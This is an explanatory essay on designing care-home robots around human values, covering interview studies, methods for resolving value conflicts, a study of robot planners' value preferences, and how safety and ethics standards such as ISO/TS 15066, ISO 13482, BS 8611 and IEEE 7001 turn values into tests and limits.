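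Zhong and Schmiedel found 22 values. At least one person chose each card, which they take as support for the list, but this is a weak test because each person made three choices for each of six tasks. Eight of the values were not on the cards: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour and mindfulness. Some of these overlap with values on the cards, as perceived control does with autonomy. But individuality, meaning attention to each resident's own needs and preferences, was the second most frequently mentioned value, after competence. A team that used only the cards might have missed it and built a robot that walked at the same speed with everyone.

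The open questions also missed some values. Zhong and Schmiedel had dropped environmental sustainability from their list before the interviews as irrelevant to this robot, and participants did not bring it up. The eight values they added did not include job security either, although 13 of the participants were caregivers or therapists discussing a machine that would do part of their work. A contact person at the home had recruited the staff, which may have made job security harder to raise.

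The groups often agreed on a value but disagreed about what it required. Everyone thought a resident should be able to refuse therapy. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try to motivate her first, but the residents did not ask for this. Residents also wanted to decide which of the robot's services to use. Some preferred to walk back from therapy alone, and one did not want to "burden" the robot. Caregivers worried that some residents could not judge the danger.

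The disagreements over privacy were mainly about whose information the robot could have. Residents seemed willing to let it know about their hobbies and former jobs so that it could make conversation, but the relatives all objected to it having information about the family. Residents also disagreed with each other about how the robot should enter their rooms. One was satisfied if it knocked and explained why it had come, while another wanted it to wait for permission.

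Residents associated respect with recognition of their right to decide for themselves. Two relatives thought the robot should be polite but also show some authority, or residents might not follow it. Only caregivers and therapists mentioned efficiency. For example, they wanted the robot to read appointments straight from the calendar.

The number of mentions doesn't show how important each value is. Autonomy came up less often than safety, but Zhong and Schmiedel point out that it was mostly relevant when a resident refused therapy, whereas a resident could fall at any point on the way to therapy. Caregivers were also the largest group, so their concerns had more chances to be counted. The researchers also acknowledge that 23 people in one Swiss home can't represent homes elsewhere.

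### Recording values and justifying them

What people value can differ from what they have reason to value, and in 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits used this point to criticize Value Sensitive Design. According to *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, she and later critics argued that the approach can't distinguish moral values from mere preferences. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren added in 2018 that it needs ethical commitments of its own. For example, a team can accurately list under "respect" the relatives' wish for a robot with some authority, but that doesn't give the team a reason to build such a robot.

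Batya Friedman and David Hendry reply that Value Sensitive Design is open to any ethical theory, and that the people involved in a project should decide what makes a value moral. This avoids imposing one school of philosophy on homes in both Switzerland and China. But the people involved don't have equal power, and if they can't agree, the manager who is paying for the robot will probably decide.

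Spiekermann and Winkler see another problem with this openness. Teams without a theory tend to add up benefits and harms, and so follow a rough utilitarianism without having chosen it. They would therefore require teams to ask all three moral questions, which broadens the discussion but doesn't settle it. Suppose a robot's commanding voice gets more residents to therapy. On the utilitarian question, that counts in the voice's favour. But asking the virtue question may reveal that residents are becoming submissive, and asking the duty question may lead the team to object to ordering adults about. The team still has to decide which answer matters most, and the theories conflict on that point.

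Spiekermann and Winkler take a deeper reply from the German philosopher Max Scheler. He held that values exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and that some are higher than others because they last longer and satisfy more deeply. On this view, a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated is mistaken, and respect ranks above efficiency. If Scheler was right, this answers the objection. But he also thought that people become aware of values through feeling, and the relatives and the residents evidently feel differently about authority. It is hard to see how either side could show the other that its feeling is accurate.

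Van Wynsberghe responded by starting from care ethics, but she then has to defend that theory to anyone who doubts it. A team can make some progress without such a theory by asking people for their reasons as well as their values, as van de Poel's account suggests. The relatives' reason was that residents might otherwise not follow the robot. That reason supports using a clear, confident voice when a resident has forgotten where she is going, but not when she has understood the reminder and said no.

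## When the listed values conflict

Asking people for their reasons settles some disagreements about values, but often both sides have good reasons. The care-home robot's camera can find a resident who has fallen in the bathroom, but it may also film her on the toilet. When she refuses medication she needs, the robot can respect her decision or do more to protect her health. Safety, privacy, health and self-determination are all on the European Parliament's list, so a designer can find support there for either choice in both cases.

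A ranked list of values would at least settle conflicts between them. If safety always took priority over privacy, for example, a robot's camera would stay on even if it made people only slightly safer and greatly reduced their privacy. Without a ranking, the designer knows which values matter but not which design to choose when two of them conflict.

Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. The camera can create a conflict between values for the resident alone, because she wants help after a fall but doesn't want anyone to see her undressed. The tablet usually creates a conflict between her and the nurse as well. They may disagree about whether autonomy is relevant to this drug, how much it matters compared with health, what it means, or what it requires the robot to do. Weighing autonomy against health more carefully will help only if they disagree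 about how much each matters.

### Four methods for one camera

Van de Poel describes four strategies for handling conflicts between values. A team can put the values on a common scale and look for the design with the best total, as cost-benefit analysis does with money. It can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. It can also rethink what the values require, or invent a design that avoids the conflict.

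Suppose a care home is choosing among three ways to detect falls. The table gives invented costs and invented scores out of 10.

| Option | Safety | Privacy | Monthly cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video: the robot films everywhere, including the bathroom, and staff can watch at any time | 9 | 1 | €40 |
| Shutter: the lens closes at the bathroom door, and staff see pictures only after an alarm | 6 | 6 | €45 |
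| Call button: the camera stays off, and the resident wears a button | 3 | 9 | €5 |

For a cost-benefit analysis, the home has to put a price on the points. Suppose it values a point of safety at €30 a month and asks residents about privacy. If they would pay €10 for each extra point, the totals are:

- Live video: 9 × €30 + 1 × €10 − €40 = €240
- Shutter: 6 × €30 + 6 × €10 − €45 = €195
- Call button: 3 × €30 + 9 × €10 − €5 = €175

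But people often want more money for giving something up than they would pay to get it. If residents wanted €40 for each point of privacy they lost, the totals would be €270, €375 and €445, and the call button would be the best option. Live video is best below about €18 a point and the call button is best above that, so the shutter is never the best option. Asking residents in a survey what they would pay for privacy, rather than what they would want for losing it, could therefore lead to live video in the bathroom.

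Cost-benefit analysis also assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another. Joseph Raz argued that part of valuing a friendship is refusing to trade it for money. A resident may likewise refuse any discount the home offers in exchange for letting strangers watch her on the toilet.

The points themselves are doubtful too. A team can probably rank the three options for privacy, but it can hardly show that the shutter is exactly five points better than live video. If it has only rankings, it runs into a theorem about collective choice that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The philosopher Maarten Franssen later applied the theorem to engineering, with values in place of voters. With at least two values and three options, no general procedure can combine the rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet four modest conditions:

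- It works whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every value favours one option over another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two options does not depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value dictates the result.

A team can avoid the theorem's conclusion by finding a common scale for the values, choosing an acceptable option instead of ranking every option, or letting one value override the others.

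Setting a minimum score for each value is an example of the second approach, and it doesn't require prices. If the home requires at least 5 for each value, only the shutter passes. If it requires 5 for safety and 7 for privacy, no option passes. If it requires 3 for each, the shutter and the call button both pass, and the home still has to choose between them. A manager could easily pick minimums that favour a product he already wants, so it is better to take them from law, technical standards or a clear moral duty. Minimums can also give odd results. With a minimum of 5 for each value, a camera that scored 10 for safety and 4 for privacy would fail, while one that scored 5 for both would pass.

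Rethinking a value can help when applying thresholds leads to a disappointing result, as in the search for a new refrigerator coolant. Manufacturers had to replace a coolant that damaged the ozone layer, and engineers set limits on toxicity, flammability and how long a substitute could stay in the atmosphere. Of the main candidates, only HFC-134a met all the limits, but environmental groups objected that it contributed too much to global warming. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant. A German testing institute approved the refrigerator because safety now meant a low risk that the whole appliance would explode, rather than a coolant that couldn't burn. Other European manufacturers followed.

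The care home could rethink safety in the same way. It could require that nobody lie helpless for more than ten minutes, rather than require a camera that sees every fall. A robot with a shutter can't see into the bathroom, but it can detect that a resident went in and hasn't come out. After a few minutes it could ask through the door whether she is all right, and call a nurse if she doesn't answer. If this raised the shutter's safety score from 6 to 8, the shutter would have the best total at any privacy price between €7 and about €36. The robot would also disturb residents who are fine but want to stay in the bathroom longer.

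This method is easy to abuse. A home could redefine privacy as "no pictures leave the building" and declare live video private. One check is to ask whether the people the value protects would accept the new definition.

A new design can sometimes serve conflicting values better than any of the original options. After a flood in the south-west Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because the estuary would lose its tides and salt water. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened.

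For the care home, the equivalent might be a pressure-sensitive floor that detects falls without taking pictures. If it scored 8 for both values and cost €60 a month, its total would be €260 with privacy valued at €10 a point and €500 at €40. That would be the best result in both cases. Live video would still be slightly safer and the call button slightly more private, so the floor would reduce the conflict without removing it. It would also create a new privacy problem by recording how often a resident gets up at night.

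These methods work better in combination. A team can use thresholds to exclude what nobody should have to accept, then look for new designs, and only then make trade-offs among the remaining options. The earlier reminder rules for the care-home robot treat refused tablets somewhat like this. Under those rules, the robot keeps a resident's refusal from the nurse only up to a point, which protects a minimum level of health and lets the resident decide above it.

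Two acceptable options may remain, with neither better overall. They need not be equally good. If they were, making one of them a euro cheaper would settle the choice, and often it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par" and argues that people can rationally commit to one of them. When the choice concerns a resident's bathroom, the resident seems a better person to make that commitment than the manufacturer.

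### What older people and carers preferred

Researchers in ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a robot companion for older people living alone, asked potential users and carers about such conflicts. They had proposed six values on philosophical grounds: autonomy, safety, privacy, independence, social connectedness and "enablement", which means helping people regain abilities. They had argued that autonomy should override the others. To see whether people agreed, they held 21 focus groups with 123 participants at four sites in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Some groups consisted of older people, some of relatives and friends who cared for them, and some of paid carers.

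The groups discussed four invented people. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot when it urges her to walk. Frank, 89, doesn't want to join the online fishing forum that his daughter suggests. Nina, 70, has a robot that refuses to help until she asks politely. Louis, 75, falls about once a week and doesn't want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law every time.

Participants mostly looked for a compromise before ranking the values. When they couldn't find one, they tended to put autonomy first, except where somebody risked serious harm. In every group, the prevailing view was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis didn't want it to. But participants would give him time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. Louis could choose the delay within narrow limits, and perhaps whom the robot should call, but he could not turn the alarm off.

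Their views on privacy depended on who would receive the information. They were mostly content for health professionals to use the robot's data for treatment, but they didn't want relatives to see medical details. Some paid carers worried that the robot would monitor their own work. Unlike some of the carers, the researchers argued that a doctor should not use the robot's records to check whether a patient is telling the truth about her medicine unless she agrees.

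Reminders to take medicine caused little controversy. Participants worried more that a robot, which never gets tired, could persist until the person gave in. They doubted that a robot could persuade as a human carer does, by listening to objections and negotiating. Paid carers were generally less willing than the other groups to give way to the older person.

Some participants argued from prior agreement that people who choose to have a robot should accept what it does. By that reasoning, a resident who agrees to reminders in January would have a weaker case for telling the robot to stop in March. The researchers also favour agreements, but they would tell people from the start how to refuse or withdraw their cooperation, possibly after a trial period.

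The study can't show how common these views are, because the researchers looked for themes and did not count opinions. They also wrote the four stories to bring out their six values, so it isn't surprising that participants recognised all six and added none. The robot was for people who lived alone and could make their own decisions, so the findings may not apply to care homes, where some residents have roommates or no longer remember what they agreed to.

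### How robot planners choose

A household robot will also meet conflicts that nobody discussed in advance. Developers increasingly use vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, to plan a robot's next action. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested which values ten of these models favour. In one scene, a hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can dry the floor, which serves safety, or try to comfort her.

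The test contains 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions, or about seven actions per scene. Han and colleagues built it with language models and an image generator, in five steps:

1. They took details of a real person from the World Values Survey, such as country, age and household size, and added a room and a time of day. A language model then wrote a scene in which a robot has to make a choice.
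2. A model proposed 17 actions for the scene, each meant to serve a different value. The values came from the HRI Value Compass and an earlier list of norms for household robots.
3. A model wrote how each person affected might react to each action. From these reactions, a model then identified the value that the action put first.
4. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view.
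5. Automatic checks and a manual review of the pictures removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

The third step matters because the same action can serve different values. Turning off a light may save energy or help a baby sleep, and the reactions of the people in the scene show which value it serves. Han and colleagues then sorted these specific values into ten broader norms, including safety, privacy, efficiency and "accommodation" (adapting to what people are doing).

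Each planner chose the most appropriate action in every scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's norm over the norms of the rejected actions. From these wins, the researchers calculated a strength, *w*, for each norm, using the Bradley–Terry model:

*probability that norm A beats norm B = w(A) ÷ (w(A) + w(B))*

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, a planner choosing between them would pick safety three times out of four. Safety actions are over three times as common in the test as privacy actions, but that alone doesn't raise safety's score, because safety would win only about half its comparisons if the planner chose at random.

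Most of the planners favoured safety and accommodation over privacy and the protection of sensitive information. A care home might accept these preferences if it could change them with an instruction, so Han and colleagues also told the planners which norm to put first. The planners chose a correct action 65% to 80% of the time when this was the norm they already favoured in the scene, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it was a different one. Random choice would have been right about 20% of the time, and six of the ten planners did worse than that when told to put a different norm first.

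Misunderstanding explains only part of this failure. Even when a planner correctly identified the norm that an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction in only 16% to 29% of cases. All ten planners did better in conflicting cases when the instruction named a specific value from the scene instead of a broad norm, but the best still reached only 31%. Training one small model on part of the test raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen.

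The study tested mostly small, openly available models as planners and did not include ChatGPT or Gemini, so stronger models may follow such instructions better. But telling a home robot that uses one of the tested planners to put privacy first is poor protection. A shutter that closes automatically at the bathroom door works regardless of the robot's plan.

Synthetic scenes let researchers give every planner the same thousands of choices without filming anyone at home. The results can reveal a planner's consistent preference or its failure to follow an instruction. But a language model wrote the reactions of the people in the scenes, so the results can't show what real people in those homes would want. Survey respondents from 64 countries supplied background details, but none judged a scene. Two of the researchers checked about 100 samples from each main stage and mostly agreed with the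 automatic checks, but their agreement doesn't establish whether a grandmother in Libya would react as the model wrote.

There is also no human score to compare with the planners' scores. Han and colleagues are concerned about the low score for privacy because other studies have found that privacy matters to users of household robots. Their concern is reasonable, but those findings don't establish how often a planner should choose privacy. The ACCOMPANY participants also put safety first when somebody might be badly hurt, so some of the planners' choices may have been right.

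### Should anyone fix the order in advance?

The European Parliament's Charter mentions a "pre-set hierarchy of values", which might help resolve such conflicts, but never sets it out. The same sentence also calls for "individual adjustments" from case to case, which fits poorly with an order fixed in advance.

A footnote to the resolution does contain a ranking, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either law. A robot that followed these laws literally would keep the camera on in the bathroom, because switching it off might allow harm. It would also have to keep pressing a resident to take a tablet she needs after she had told it to stop.

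There is still a case for ranking the values. *Designing for Values*, a textbook chapter, argues that every design process establishes a loose, often implicit hierarchy of values anyway. The planners in Han and colleagues' test also had default preferences, which a care home could not have found in a brochure. A published order at least lets residents object before the robot arrives. It also makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict, which matters most when there is no time to deliberate. German law, for example, gives human life priority when a self-driving car cannot avoid all harm.

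A strict ranking is much less suitable for the care home, because lower values count only when two options tie on the top one. With safety first, the home would choose live video over the pressure-sensitive floor, gaining one point of safety but losing seven of privacy. With privacy first, it would choose the call button, giving up five points of safety to gain one of privacy. Neither order would select the floor, although it scores well on both values.

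The ACCOMPANY participants' preferences don't fit a strict ranking either. The participants put autonomy above safety when the danger was small but reversed the order when it was serious. A ranking also doesn't define the values it ranks, so putting autonomy first would not have reconciled the two teams with opposite rules for reporting a refused tablet.

A ranking of values that suits people now may also stop suiting them. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues object in *Value Change and Technological Design* that existing design methods tend to treat values as static, although sustainability, for example, was not always a relevant value in energy technology. The meaning of a value can also change, as van de Poel shows with Google Glass, spectacles whose built-in camera people found intrusive even when it wasn't recording. Designers had treated privacy as control of information, and now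 had to consider people's sense of private space. A resident might similarly feel watched by a robot at her bathroom door, even with its camera shutter closed.

A care home could avoid most of these problems by ranking specific rules instead of whole values. Its first rule might be that nobody lies helpless for more than ten minutes. As long as that rule is met, each resident would decide where the robot may film and who may see the pictures. The home would consider cost only when choosing between arrangements that the resident accepts. It could review the order every year with residents and staff, and change it if, for example, the robot's questions through the bathroom door upset people more than expected.

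## How technical standards turn values into tests and limits

One care home can decide that nobody should lie helpless for more than ten minutes, while another may settle on twenty. A technical standard can give both homes the same limit. Standards committees work best when they can attach a number and a test to a value, so existing robot standards protect residents from physical injury far better than they protect their dignity.

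### Who writes a standard, and who pays

An ISO standard begins as a proposal to the national standards bodies. If enough of them support it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on successive versions. A full draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

The experts' employers normally pay for their time and travel. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in one such group, describes meetings of several days at which manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the wording in detail. Testing companies take part too. In Intertek's *From industrial robots to everyday life part 1* (2026), a member of the working group on service robots recalls joining out of curiosity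 after seeing robots greet hotel guests and deliver food in China and Japan. These people know the machines well, but their employers sell robots, parts or tests, and care home residents have no employer to pay for them to attend.

Outsiders can comment on a proposed standard through their national body. When ISO proposed a standard for self-balancing robots in 2025, the MTA, a British trade association, explained in *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal* that the UK's robotics committee would receive comments before deciding on the national response. Other outsiders, such as a resident's daughter, could also have commented if they had heard of the proposal before the April deadline.

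Readers usually have to buy the finished text of a standard. The Robot Report lists the new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, at $244 for American customers. CEN's *Robotics* (2024) lists even the draft successor to the care-robot standard at €63.42. These prices are small for a manufacturer but may well deter a residents' council that wants to know which tests a robot in its building had to pass.

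### From "do no harm" to newtons

Factory robots are the clearest example of a value being turned into a number. Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences, so nobody needed to know how hard one could safely bump into a person. Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, so some contact is likely. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, which limits the pressure and force on each region of the body. Pressure matters because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat pad pushed with the same force.

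The table gives some of the limits for lasting contact, as when an arm traps someone against a table.

| Body region | Point tested for pressure | Maximum pressure (N/cm²) | Maximum force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Chewing muscle | 110 | 65 |
| Chest | Breastbone | 120 | 140 |
| Abdomen | Abdominal muscle | 140 | 110 |
| Hands and fingers | Back of the weaker hand | 190 | 140 |
| Thighs and knees | Thigh muscle | 250 | 220 |

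A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. Both limits double for a brief knock from which the person can recoil, except on the head and face, where the specification allows no such contact.

The pressure limits come from pain tests at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, increasing the pressure until each person said it was starting to hurt. The force limits come from a review of 188 earlier sources, conducted to find the loads at which minor injuries such as bruises begin.

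An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

*maximum speed = F ÷ √(μ × k)*

Here *F* is the force limit for a brief knock and *k* is the stiffness of the body region. The combined mass *μ* depends on the effective masses of the body region and the robot: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(body) + 1/*m*(robot).

Suppose a robot arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries nothing. Half of that, 10 kg, counts as its effective mass. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the reduced mass *μ* is 8 kg. With a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may approach a worker's chest at up to 0.63 metres per second. It may approach her hand at up to 1.36 metres per second, because a hand weighs little and moves away when hit. A sharp tool would lower both speeds, because the pressure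 limit would then apply first.

After nearly eight years of work, ISO incorporated the specification into a full standard, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) classifies ISO 10218 as a "Type C" standard, which covers a particular kind of machine and takes precedence over more general safety standards when they conflict. The new edition also replaces the idea of a collaborative robot with that of collaborative applications. This is a sensible correction, because a robot arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

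These figures depend on several moral choices by the committee as well as on measurement. It chose the onset of pain as the threshold for pressure, when it could have chosen injury or any unwelcome touch. It also set each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the readings. Read literally, that means three readings in four were at or below the limit, so most of those adults would have felt at least the beginning of pain at that limit. Both choices are defensible for trained workers who are paid to be there, but harder to defend for an 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones, and nobody like her was among the 100 healthy adults tested.

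### The standard for care robots

The care-home robot instead falls under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition is still current. The standard's revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO says the new edition reached the final-draft stage in July 2025, but *ARC* (2026), a September proposal for governing autonomous robots, still cites the 2014 edition.

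That standard has no table like the one above. When it appeared, ISO warned that complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions did not yet exist. The standard requires makers to identify their robot's hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them. Its successor's requirements take into account the conditions of physical contact.

Critics object that the standard protects little besides people's bodies. Its scope extends to pets and property where appropriate, but not to privacy. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of what the public wants from robots meant to improve wellbeing, adds that the standard does not appear to cover psychological or emotional safety. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, found gaps even in its treatment of safety and called for a new standard for robots in public places.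 Feeding robots are an example of what the tests leave out. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga (2020), in *"Oh, Dignity too?" Said the Robot*, report that engineers hope these robots will give people more privacy and intimacy at meals. A safety inspector can check how hard the spoon hits someone's teeth, but has no test for whether the robot makes meals more private.

A safety standard can reasonably focus on safety and leave privacy to privacy laws. Safety engineers also have less research to draw on outside physical safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on standards or on social and ethical questions.

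But the reply fails when a psychological effect causes physical harm. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, the Swiss nursing-home study, participants worried that an unexpected fright could endanger residents. If a care-home robot came silently round a corner, a startled resident could step back, fall and break her hip, even though the robot had applied no force to her.

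Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that safety depends on both the robot and the person, because a robot changes what a person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its related guidance acknowledge hazards without contact, such as unpredictable behaviour, but they lack a binding criterion or a test. A criterion for the corridor would not be especially hard to write. It could require the robot to make a sound that nine out of ten residents notice at three metres. But somebody would have to choose the proportion and the distance, and test the sound with residents who are hard of hearing.

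### BS 8611: hazards that leave no bruise

The British Standards Institution (BSI) tried to extend the method to other values in BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots, published in 2016 and revised in 2023. The guide uses terms from safety engineering. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and the ethical risk depends on the harm's likelihood and severity. In an ethical risk assessment, a team looks for hazards, estimates each risk, finds ways to reduce it, and checks that they work.

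The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, commercial and financial, environmental, and those that arise from a robot's application. Three of the societal ones, in paraphrase, look like this:

| Ethical hazard | Possible harm | Suggested remedy | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Confusion, and later a loss of trust | Avoid misleading looks and behaviour, and make clear that the machine is a robot | Software tests, trials with users, expert advice |
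| Loss of privacy | Data reach people who should not have them | Justify what the robot collects, control who gets it, and obtain informed consent | Software tests |
| Addiction to the robot | Dependence, isolation, lost abilities | Make people aware of the danger and choose uses carefully | Trials with users |

BS 8611 covers more of the European Parliament's concerns than the safety standards do, including employment and equal access. UK-RAS Network's white paper *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* describes a hazard that an engineer could easily overlook. In some Australian quarries, most equipment operators were Aboriginal women, so autonomous machines threatened the jobs of one of the country's most disadvantaged groups. The remedy was a retraining scheme rather than a change to the machines.

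For the care-home robot, an assessment of the third hazard in the table might run as follows (the details are invented):

1. *Hazard.* The robot never tires of a conversation and never ends one.
2. *Harm.* A resident who used to spend her afternoons in the lounge stays in her room, and loses touch with the people there.
3. *Risk.* Staff think this likely for three of the home's 40 residents, and serious for one, who has no visitors.
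4. *Remedy.* The robot does not start conversations during meals or group activities. When one begins, it tells her so and offers to walk her there.
5. *Check.* The home compares lounge attendance in the month before the robot arrives with attendance three months later, and asks residents who have stopped coming why they stopped.
6. *Remaining risk.* The resident may still prefer the robot. The home accepts this if she says so in private, and keeps inviting her.

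This is far better than a promise to respect human contact, because it gives named people a task and a deadline. However, the assessment has no numerical limit comparable to 140 newtons, so one team may accept three withdrawn residents while another would return the robot over one. The team also has to weigh a resident's human contact against her freedom to choose a machine, and calling the problem a "risk" doesn't settle that tradeoff.

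BS 8611 is guidance, so it recommends measures but contains no requirements. A maker can't claim to comply with it, and a testing company can't certify that a robot complies. BSI kept it as guidance in the 2023 revision.

### IEEE 7001: degrees of transparency

Transparency is easier to grade than companionship. IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. The groups need different information. For example, an investigator wants a recording of what happened before a fall, which would be of little use to the resident.

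For users, the levels in outline are these, with examples from the care home:

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot calls the nurse and offers no explanation |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works and behaves in typical situations | A leaflet explains when it calls a nurse |
| 2 | Interactive training | The resident practises refusing a tablet |
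| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done | She asks why it called the nurse |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given case | She asks what would happen if she refused tomorrow |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and situation | It explains each step, more simply if she seems confused |

A buyer can use the levels to assess an existing robot or to specify what a new one must offer. The care home might require level 4 for residents, because the answer to a "what if" question comes before the decision and can still affect it. Level 5 could be worse for many residents, because few people want a commentary on everything a machine does.

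The levels mainly grade which explanations are available. They don't ensure that a resident with dementia understands the explanations or dares to ask for them. If a language model writes the answers, someone also needs to check that they give the robot's actual reasons and not just plausible ones.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid robots went on sale before their safety standard was ready. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots, and that many humanoids still need a person to operate them remotely.

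Robots that balance on two legs create a problem that older standards did not have to solve. The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power, but a balancing robot may then fall on somebody. ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, two stages short of a final draft. Novanta says development began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, counts 40 to 50 experts at a meeting in Barcelona.

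This standard will not apply to the care home even when it is finished, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO refers makers of other mobile robots to standards such as ISO 13482.

Other groups are working on how humanoids behave around people. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's plan for future standards, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), mainly requests new tests of stability and falling, and guidance on interaction with people, according to Prather's summary in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. In *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, HRI4Humanoids asks experts about social behaviour, including how close a robot should stand, how it should touch people and where it should look. Those questions concern dignity much more directly than a force limit does. ISO's working draft on the data that developers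 use to train humanoids also covers privacy.

The standards published so far mostly measure performance. ISO published its first standard for legged robots around the start of September 2026, according to a Chinese state television report (吴, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, 2026). Testers can use it to compare how well robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles.

China has also issued six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. E Lei, whose robotics centre led the drafting of the part on movement, explains them in an interview with the newspaper 北京日报, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A humanoid should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and fragile or soft ones 85% of the time. It must be able to walk at 1 metre per second on flat ground, but the recommended maximum near people is 0.5 metres per second. That is slightly below the 0.63 metres per second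 calculated above for a robot arm and a worker's chest, though a humanoid can do damage by falling at any walking speed.

### Who gave the committee the right?

Lee objects mainly that committees settle questions of value while appearing to settle technical ones. One of his examples is the question "Whose gait sets the baseline?" If a home robot predicts people's movements from those of healthy adults, it will treat a shuffling resident as an anomaly. Lee argues that committees can't avoid choosing a baseline, so they should at least choose it openly and with the people it affects. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet they have no systematic representation in the working groups.

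The pain limits support Lee's argument. Choosing the 75th percentile over the 25th meant deciding how many workers may be hurt a little so that robots can move faster. No parliament voted on that choice, and few of the workers will ever see the standard. The problem grows when legislators give legal weight to a standard, as the EU does with harmonised standards.

Defenders of standards bodies can answer that somebody has to choose a number, and a parliament would do it worse. E Lei describes the Chinese figures as minimums and says they came out of repeated discussions with leading firms, start-ups and the organisations that will use the robots. On this view, a standard is a practical agreement that its drafters can correct when experience shows it is wrong.

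This argument is convincing for the grasping rates, where a poor figure mostly costs the industry money. It is weaker for limits that protect people who were not in the discussion. Revision is also slow. The last two editions of ISO 10218 are 14 years apart, and ISO 13482 has gone 12 years without a new one. Lee warns that an assumption becomes much harder to change once makers have built products around it. Perlo and colleagues propose relying more on industry, because large international bodies may be too slow for robots that develop so fast. That might well produce standards sooner, but with even fewer outsiders involved.

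Dividing the decisions between engineers and others would answer much of the objection. Engineers should decide how to measure pressure on a breastbone, or what counts as an explanation on request. Legislators, or buyers who have consulted the people affected, should decide how much pressure is acceptable and how much explanation people are owed. IEEE 7001 already comes close to this by defining levels of transparency and leaving others to choose among them. ISO could do the same for pain by publishing thresholds at several percentiles and letting labour inspectors, employers and unions argue about which to use.

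### Do makers use the ethics standards?

There is little evidence that robot makers follow BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design. Products can't be certified under it, so customers won't know whether a maker has followed it. Safety standards do provide certificates. For example, Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that partly detaches to become a wheelchair, received one under ISO 13482 in 2014.

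Researchers cite these documents. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) mentions BS 8611 as a sign that the ethical debate is moving towards standards, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) refers to the paper that first set out IEEE 7001. The British roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues worked through an ethical risk assessment for an imaginary robot teddy bear. Their example helps teams learn the method, but neither it nor the citations show what happens inside companies.

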